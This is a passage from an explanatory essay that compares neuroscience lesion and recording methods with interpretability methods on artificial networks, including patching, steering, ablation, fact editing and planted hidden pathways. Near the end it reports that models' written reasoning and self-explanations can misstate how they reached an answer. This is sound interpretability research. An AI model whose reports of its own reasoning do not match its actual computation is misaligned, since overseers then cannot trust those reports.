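One way to separate these explanations is to silence neurons and check whether the choice signal around them remains. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) did this in four monkeys, two with electrodes in MT and two in V4, a visual area that responds to shapes. They recorded local field potentials, voltage changes produced by many cells and their inputs. These signals continue even when muscimol has stopped the local neurons from firing.

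After silencing, the choice probability of fast fluctuations (70 to 150 cycles per second) fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which is no better than chance. For slower fluctuations (30 to 70 cycles per second), it fell only from 0.526 to 0.521. Because the slower choice signal survived without any local spikes, it must have arrived from elsewhere.

Hou and colleagues interpret the loss of the faster signal as evidence that it normally contributes to the choice. This inference is weaker because fast fluctuations closely follow local spiking. They would lose their choice signal when the spikes stopped even if those spikes had only been responding to feedback.

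Another experiment silenced neurons at a later stage, where the brain may detect that the evidence has reached the threshold. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) describes injections of muscimol into one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. The monkeys' choices and reaction times fitted a model in which the threshold for choosing the affected side had risen by 31.9 per cent. In the simple model described earlier, with no net motion and the other threshold unchanged, that rise would reduce choices of the affected side from 50 to about 43 per cent.

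The injections also slowed simple eye movements by about 50 milliseconds, so the silenced neurons have a role in both movement and ending the decision. In half of the experiments, the researchers recorded from LIP at the same time. Recording across the brain with probes in the same way would show which choice signals change when the threshold does.

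## Checking the methods on machines that can be fully inspected

Researchers who silence LIP in a monkey cannot check their conclusions against a known answer, because nobody knows for certain which part of the brain judges the direction of moving dots. They can test their methods against a known answer on a computer chip, because engineers know what every part does. Artificial neural networks fall in between, because no one designed their inner workings but researchers can read and change every activation. Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a network to see whether a method finds it.

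### Three video games on one chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough that a simulation of the chip could run old video games. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring map and could record from every transistor at once.

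A transistor is a tiny switch. Small groups of transistors add binary digits or store a number, and the processor uses these groups to carry out a program one instruction at a time. Jonas and Kording treated three programs, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the same animal. They damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

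Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. In an animal, those 186 would look like an important discovery. Researchers have particular confidence in a double dissociation, which *Methods matter* describes as damage to one area impairing function A but not B, while damage to another impairs B but not A. Finding one transistor whose damage stopped only Donkey Kong and another whose damage stopped only Space Invaders would meet that standard.

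Yet the chip has no transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong. Its transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If Donkey Kong had to subtract one number from another before drawing its first picture, and the other two games did not, damage to a transistor in the subtraction circuit would stop only Donkey Kong. If Jonas and Kording had tested a fourth game that also subtracts early on, or let Pitfall run for another minute, they might have found the same transistor "necessary for two games" on the same chip. The damage did stop the game, but that doesn't reveal the transistor's function.

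Recording from the chip was also misleading. The switching of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they examined had no direct role in setting it. This was probably because the switching and the brightness both changed from one stage of the game to the next. Drowsiness can similarly make an unrelated neuron appear to predict a mouse's choices.

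They also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components. Some matched real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches explain very little about how the chip computes, although a neuroscientist would probably count them as a success.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accepted that brains differ from processors. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, neurons are noisy, and evolution does not work like a small team of engineers. The chip also has little redundancy. Damaging a single transistor stopped at least one game in 55 per cent of cases, whereas losing one neuron would hardly affect a mouse. This last objection is weaker for small nervous systems, where one cell can matter a lot.

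Forcing a transistor on is more like making a neuron fire constantly than like removing it, so some of the 1,946 harmful cases may have resulted from disruption elsewhere rather than from the loss of the transistor's normal function.

A better objection is that no careful experimenter would choose these behaviours. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, while neuroscientists try to design tasks that separate one function from another, as Steinmetz and colleagues did with their wheel-turning mice. Jonas and Kording agreed that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. They described their study as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods.

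*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* attributes more of the problem to damaging one element at a time. Local damage can have effects throughout a network, even in parts not directly connected to the damaged one, and testing every element separately does not solve this.

These are good reasons not to conclude that neuroscience is failing, but they don't justify inferring that a part is for a behaviour because the behaviour stops without it. If the part belonged to a general-purpose circuit, that inference would be just as wrong with cleaner damage and a better task.

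### Four methods and their laboratory counterparts

Some of the objections to the chip don't apply to artificial neural networks, which are shaped by training rather than by an engineer and spread their work over many units. Researchers study these networks with four main methods, most of which resemble earlier experiments on animals.

| Method | What the researcher does | Nearest laboratory counterpart |
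|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a property from the activations | Decoding a choice from recorded neurons |
| Ablation | Removes a unit or direction, or fixes its value | Silencing or destroying neurons |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | Firing a neuron in the pattern recorded during the behaviour |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations | Stimulating neurons with current or light |

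A direction here is a list of numbers, one per unit, like the weights of the linear discriminant in the leech study. Steering replaces the activations **a** with **a** + α**v**, where **v** is the direction and α sets the strength.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activations during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

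Often the answer changes only partly. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) measures the effect as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's score for the original answer. "Clean" is the run that supplies the activations and "corrupted" is the run that receives them. If "Paris" scores 8 in the Eiffel Tower run, 2 in the Colosseum run and 5 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference.

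Patching is the method that least closely matches a laboratory experiment. To do exactly the same in a leech, experimenters would have to record the voltages of a group of cells while the animal swam, then force those voltages on the same cells during a trial when it was about to crawl. Kupfermann and Weiss similarly required experimenters to fire a command neuron in its normal pattern.

Several of the tests below involve parts of a language model's layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of units called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

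### Are the most selective units the most important?

An image classifier may contain a unit that responds strongly to cats and weakly to everything else. It seems natural to assume that the network needs this unit to recognise cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested that assumption in three networks that classified images. They gave each unit a selectivity score,

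selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for other images scores 0.8. The researchers then ablated units by fixing their activations at zero, and measured how much worse the network became.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it did. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In one that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm, mainly in the early layers. In a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, selective units were again no more important than the others. The selectivity score would miss a unit that carried a little information about every class, but the researchers got similar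 results with a measure that counts such information.

The early-discriminating leech cells that Briggman and colleagues tested had been just as poor a guide to influence.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) later complicated the result by reporting that some units matter a good deal for particular classes, though little for overall accuracy. Such effects are easy to miss because overall accuracy averages over all classes. If a test has 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit makes the network fail completely on one of them, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

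*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing units one at a time can also hide their importance if others carry the same information. In experiments described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original finding for single units, but found signs that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they removed many units together. Leavitt and Morcos instead discouraged selectivity during training, so that the network never came to rely on it. They later found that networks with less selectivity were more robust to naturally corrupted images.

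The 2018 result therefore holds for the effect of removing one unit on a trained network's overall performance, but it does not show that selective units are useless. Anyone looking for the units behind a choice should measure that choice, and test groups of units as well as single ones.

### When later layers make up for a missing one

A trained network can actively compensate for the loss of a part, as well as rely on spare copies. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer. Then they ablated the layer, replacing its output with output from other prompts, and measured how far the score fell.

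Removing a layer should lower the score of the preferred answer by at least as much as the layer directly contributed, since later layers also lose the information it supplied. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In one example, when the researchers removed the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less.

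In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A layer that directly contributed 10 points would therefore seem to contribute about 3 if measured by ablation alone.

A null result is even harder to interpret. Suppose a component adds 5 to a score. If a later component always subtracts whatever the first one added, the final score is 0 with or without the first component. If the later component adds 5 only when the first one is missing, the final score is 5 either way. Ablating the first component has no effect in either network, although in an ordinary run its contribution is cancelled in the first network and makes up the whole score in the second.

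Monkeys took hundreds of trials to make up for a silenced LIP, and leeches took weeks to crawl again after researchers cut the nerve cord. The language model compensated within a single run, with no learning, so testing it sooner would not avoid the compensation. But researchers can watch it happen, or prevent it by holding every later component at its original value, which no one can do in a monkey.

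It is not clear why a model can compensate for a removed layer, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. One suggested cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it.

Later work suggests that the way layers normally interact is part of the explanation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two contributions point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of the families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two contributions are equally large, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

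This happened in runs where nothing had been removed. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer may therefore also reduce the next layer's correction, which makes the damage look smaller.

The models learn this behaviour during training. In one, the pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. It was missing from GPT-2, an older model that many of the classic studies used, and from Microsoft's Phi models.

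Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes some of them. If so, a probe could correctly read a coming choice from one layer even though the next layer then removes that signal.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If researchers have found where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers.

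The researchers located the facts with causal tracing, a form of patching. In their example, a model has a 0.923 probability of completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. They then restore the original activations one place at a time. The places where this makes "Seattle" likely again seem to carry the fact.

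The researchers changed the facts with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP. If tracing found the right places, ROME should have worked best there. At layer 6, its usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

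The second figure is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems. ROME was more than 96 per cent successful, on average, at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that success is itself a problem, because it means an edit can work where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

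They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some do. An edit elsewhere can override what those layers supply.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the same point with a behaviour instead of a fact. An earlier study used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that steering 16 random heads worked much worse, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

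However, the probes and the steering directions came from the same activations. A head with poor probe accuracy would also get a poor steering direction, so the comparison was unfair to the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as retraining across all the heads.

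They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five could each produce the full effect alone, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. If that proportion held throughout the model, about 200 heads could each make it truthful on their own. A researcher who found only one of them would have an impressive result and might well call that head a "truthfulness head".

The experiment shows that success at one location means little until someone has tried equally hard at others. But training an edit is a much more powerful intervention than passing current into a neuron, because training searches for whatever input will push the rest of the network to the desired result. We therefore can't conclude that stimulating random leech neurons would make the animal swim.

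### Patches that work through an idle pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can mislead when a researcher copies only one direction instead of a whole component, even though patching uses activations that the model itself produced and so ought to be safer than steering.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units' activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

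y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output always equals the input. Unit 3 does all the work. Unit 1 follows the input but has no connection to the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always at zero.

If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change unit 3. The patch used the difference between the two inputs in unit 1, which has no influence on the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally inactive.

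The researchers found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model normally completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Its output depends partly on a signal about the order of the names, so copying that signal from a sentence with the names swapped should push it towards "John". The table shows how far different patches reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed on average.

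| What the researchers copied | Hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the patch lost most of its effect when the researchers left out the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Copying all of the MLP's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The MLP evidently did not carry the signal in normal use. The residual stream passed the same checks easily, so patching along a direction can also correctly identify where the signal is carried.

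This helps explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to changing activations along one direction, and that it can work through the same kind of idle pathway. An edit could therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even good explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the examples in real models came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The first objection has some force, since Makelov and colleagues noted that describing the three-unit network in rotated coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one. The objection applies less well to the MLP, where copying everything failed to produce the effect of copying a part.

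*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also switch on hidden pathways that give the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found a way to check by planting such pathways in four language models. They set the thresholds just too high for any of the test prompts to activate the pathways, so the models' answers to those prompts stayed the same. An intervention that pushed the activations past a threshold, however, could trigger a pathway. By disabling the pathways, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which of their 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

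They first used a search procedure to find the most effective direction to patch. In a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successful patches got most of their effect from a planted pathway when that pathway was one of the three kinds easiest to detect. The search was optimised only for the right output, which the planted pathway could easily produce.

Checking whether the patched activations looked unusual did not help tell misleading patches from genuine ones. Two standard measures of distance from normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, on the same scale as choice probability, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The misleading patches tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

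A better test was to hold the later units within their normal ranges and measure how much of the patch's effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway drove individual units outside those ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version did better in only some cases.

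These pathways were planted, so the high percentages do not show how often patching misleads researchers in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Wu and colleagues may so far be right that the problem is uncommon in ordinary use, although this test would miss pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

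### Combining the methods

A successful probe shows that a location contains information about a choice, but the rest of the network may not use it. Ablation can show that a component matters under the conditions tested, but finding no effect is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter unless the researcher has checked whether other components compensated for its loss. Steering shows that a location can influence the output. Patching comes closest to showing what a component does in a normal run, provided that the patch leaves the network in a state it could have reached without intervention.

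Researchers can check for each of these weaknesses. When a patch along one direction succeeds, they can copy the whole component and see whether the effect survives. This check exposed the idle pathway in GPT-2. They can also compare an edit with the best edit at random locations, as Wang and Veitch did. If ablating a component has no effect, they can measure whether later layers have changed, then ablate those layers too.

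*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a demanding standard for a proposed circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the result should hold for new examples. Researchers should patch unrelated activations as a control. A general-purpose circuit like the chip's adder could still meet much of this standard for one task, so researchers also need to test other tasks that might use it.

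Even then, the component could be a relay. The imaginary neuron R, which only relayed a decision to swim, would pass all four kinds of test. To tell a relay from the place where a choice forms, researchers would need to use inputs that contain reasons for both outcomes and patch the signals for each reason separately. Before those signals combine, changing one should alter the outcome only when the other is weak enough. A relay carries only the result, so it would have no separate signals to patch.

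## The search for decisions inside artificial neural networks

To find where an ordinary trained network makes a choice, researchers need to predict the choice from its activations, then change those activations and see whether the choice changes. Three groups have done both, with networks that play chess, push boxes around a board and write rhyming verse.

### Two moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built around a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The program normally combines the network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a single pass through the network, without the search. A single pass is enough to play at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network might find good moves just by recognising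 patterns on the board, or it might also compute what happens later in the game.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the network Leela Chess Zero solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on something it has computed about h4.

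Leela has 15 layers and processes the 64 squares the way a language model processes tokens, so each square has its own activations in every layer. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the best move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

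At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the changed square or the first move's landing square also had large effects, as expected. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

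One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information one square takes from another. Setting only the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. So in some puzzles the choice of move depends heavily on one of about 1.5 million attention weights, though in most it does not.

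The researchers also trained a probe that predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. But the probe was given the first move's landing square, so it predicted what would follow that move, not which first move Leela would choose. The puzzles were also ones that Leela was already known to solve. The evidence that the future move influences the present one comes from the patching.

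Sacrifices may also have made the effect look more general than it is. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece. The results were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a choice between moves would seem to require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it processes more than one line and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. The network may still not play the move that look-ahead favours. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concluded that learned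 preferences can override look-ahead. A researcher could therefore find a good move represented in the middle layers and wrongly conclude that the network would play it.

### Choosing a route in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game over 250 million moves. Nobody had given it a separate model for predicting the results of its actions.

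The network stores 32 numbers for each square of an 8-by-8 board in each of its three layers, and updates them three times before every move. One probe used the 32 numbers for a square to predict whether the next box to leave that square would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it. A second probe did the same for the player's movements. Both performed far better than probes given only the board.

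When drawn on the board, the predictions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, long before the boxes moved. In one level, the predicted route first followed an obvious path that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. Only two trials in the leech recordings had seemed to change course in this way. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the predictions grew more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

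To test whether the routes mattered, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. Without intervention, the network took the short one. The researchers then added the probe's direction for "never" at squares along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the direction for its first step. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by the long route after this change.

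| Layer changed | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is close to the experiment needed for the imaginary relay neuron. The intervention switched the network from one possible outcome to the other, instead of just stopping it from solving the level.

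Pushes in random directions sent the player the long way in about 30 per cent of levels, but the results varied widely among the five random sets, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points. A researcher who tried only one random direction could, by chance, have reported a "long-route direction". The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they are not 200 independent tests. The researchers also repeated the "never" part at every step, so the results don't show whether one brief push would have been enough.

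### A rhyme chosen before its line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, starts looking for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of verse. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million "features", which are active more rarely than the units and often have a recognisable meaning. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line's seven words.

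Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to end the line with "habit", and changed the words leading up to it. Adding a "green" feature from another poem could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change at any token other than the line break had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

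Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The imitation network may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise, so we cannot infer from this rate how often the model plans. More generally, they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes.

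Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a much simpler method on 23 openly available models. For example, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. This switched the rhyme in every model. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering in most of them.

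They also checked whether the words in between had changed to suit the new ending. They gave the model each second line without the first line or its own final word, and had it fill in that word again. The model often produced the new rhyme from the remaining words alone, although nothing in the prompt now indicated that the line had to rhyme.

The line break was less important than it had seemed in Claude. Steering worked at the last word of the first line in all 23 models, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, patching just two attention heads restored between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect in four couplets. In the couplet where the patch restored 66 per cent, though, the original wording was still more likely.

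### The swim-or-crawl experiment on a language model

The leech experiments gave a nerve cord the same shock repeatedly. The obvious equivalent for a language model is to run one prompt many times, sort the replies by outcome, and look for the earliest difference in activations between the outcomes.

When a language model runs twice with the same prompt and settings, the computation before the first token is in principle identical, though rounding in the hardware can cause tiny differences. The runs otherwise differ only once a program has drawn different tokens from the probabilities that the model produced, so there is no earlier difference to find. By contrast, two leeches, or one leech at two moments, may already differ before the shock arrives.

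A probe trained on many different prompts can seem to predict the outcome before the model generates its first token, but it may only be detecting differences between the prompts. Comparing recordings from leeches touched at the front with recordings from leeches touched at the rear has the same problem, because the neural activity may differ due to where the leech was touched rather than what it decided.

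For a single prompt, a better question is at which token the outcome is settled. Let q be the probability that the reply will end in outcome A, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Before each new token,

q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

where p₁ is the probability of drawing the first possible token, q₁ is the probability of outcome A once that token is in place, and so on. Suppose q is 0.5 and the next token will be either "and" (60 per cent) or "but" (40 per cent). If outcome A follows "and" 80 per cent of the time and "but" 5 per cent of the time, the average is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. Drawing "but" nearly rules out outcome A. At another point in the reply, q might stay at 0.5 whichever word comes next.

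In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a forking token if it changes the outcome of a reply and not only its wording. They expected such tokens to be rare. Some forks are unsurprising, since a story about Billy waking up in a hotel will differ from one about him waking up in a spaceship. But they also found forks at tokens as minor as punctuation marks. They argue that forks in unexpected places would suggest that the model has no planned answer and that the outcome depends on each token as the program draws it.

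The method takes a lot of computation because researchers estimate q by generating many replies from the same starting point. With 100 replies, an estimate near 50 per cent has a standard error of five percentage points, and doing this at each of 200 tokens takes 20,000 replies. The results are less likely to mislead, though, because every alternative tested is a token the model could have produced in ordinary use, whereas patching and steering can create states that it could not.

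The value of q also limits how accurate any probe can be. The model's activations depend only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so they contain no information about later random draws. If q is 0.8, even the best possible probe will be right only 80 per cent of the time. Nobody can calculate such a limit for the leech, because nobody knows how much of its behaviour is random.

In the "and" or "but" example, the two runs differ because of a random number generated outside the network. The network determines that this token will matter and how much, but it does not pick the token. If the program always takes the most likely token instead, every run of the prompt ends the same way, so the outcome is settled from the start. Even then, the network may need hundreds of tokens to compute the outcome, and there may be no probe that can read it at the beginning.

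Planning and forking can coexist. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so a model might prepare two endings there, and the next few tokens could then determine which one it writes.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, so that text is a natural place to look for the choice. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that matter most, partly by replacing a sentence with one that meant something different and having the model generate the rest again. The most influential sentences tended to set out a plan or go back on an earlier step. In those cases, the written reasoning seems to affect the answer.

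In other cases the answer may come first. Maar and colleagues asked questions that suggested a particular noun, using pairs such as "eye" and "heart" that need different articles. In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question changed both the noun in the reply and the article before it, from "an" to "a" or the reverse. The article comes only one word before the noun, and choosing it is hardly reasoning, but the result shows an unwritten answer influencing the words that come before it.

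Maar and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that supported it. They infer that the answer must have been present before the reasoning. This is plausible but does not strictly follow. Because the nudge was still in the prompt while the model wrote, it could have influenced each sentence in turn without any answer being stored at the start.

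One way to test whether reasoning affects a model's decision would be to make the model answer immediately. Suppose it chooses B in 95 per cent of runs when it reasons first. If it also chooses B 95 per cent of the time without reasoning, the reasoning probably did little. If it chooses B only 50 per cent of the time without reasoning, it needed the reasoning to choose B so consistently, even though an observer could have predicted the answer from the beginning.

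Models can compute steps that they never write down. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active while the model computed its answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Researchers looking for a decision inside a model therefore can't rely on its explanation or its written reasoning.

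### One unit or one direction

The "rabbit" feature is a pattern that the imitation network learned, and adding it to the model changes many units at once. The equivalent in the leech would be passing a different current into each of a hundred cells. The feature is therefore not a command neuron, even though stimulating it produces a rhyme and suppressing it produces a different one.

The steering direction of Maar and colleagues is even closer to the leech population analysis. It is the difference between two average patterns, like the linear discriminant without its correction for shared noise. Leaving out the correction may be an advantage for an intervention. In the earlier example with two imaginary cells, adding the discriminant's weights to the activity would have pushed cell B, which carried no choice signal, almost as hard as cell A. Adding the simple difference would have pushed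 only cell A.

Bush and colleagues changed the route by adding their probes' weights to the activations, though some of what they added may have had no effect on it.

Finding a direction that works is also weaker evidence than finding a unit that works. A layer with 32 units has only 32 units to test but infinitely many directions, and training can find one that produces the desired output, as it did in Wang and Veitch's randomly chosen attention heads.

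Single neurons may still be more informative than researchers assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that most neurons in the models it studied had one recognisable role. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions depend mostly on relatively few neurons at any one moment. But the error is averaged over a great deal of text, so the removal could still have a large effect on one rare choice.

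Among these artificial networks, the chess network comes closest to a single-cell result, because changing one attention weight sometimes changed its move. But an attention weight is more like a synapse than a neuron, because it controls how much information passes between two squares.

### Can a direction that switches a behaviour on also select it?

Steering has the same weakness as stimulating cell 204 in a feeding leech. A direction may be able to force a behaviour even if it normally has little influence on whether that behaviour occurs.

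Suppose that each unit of activity along some direction adds 0.5 to the log odds of outcome A. Steering by 10 units then raises the probability of A from 50 per cent to 99 per cent. But if activity along that direction normally varies by only 0.1 units between prompts, this variation raises the probability only to 51 per cent. Steering along the direction can therefore change the outcome greatly even though the direction's normal variation hardly affects it. The same could be true of a direction that makes a chatbot refuse a request.

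To show that a direction selects a behaviour, researchers would first have to find that its ordinary activity differs between prompts or tokens that lead to different outcomes. They would then set it to the value it ordinarily has before the other outcome, and no higher, and see whether that outcome follows. Maar and colleagues added 1.5 times the average difference, which slightly overshoots that value. They report that adding the average difference itself often works too, though less consistently. This is good evidence that rhyme information at that token matters in ordinary use.

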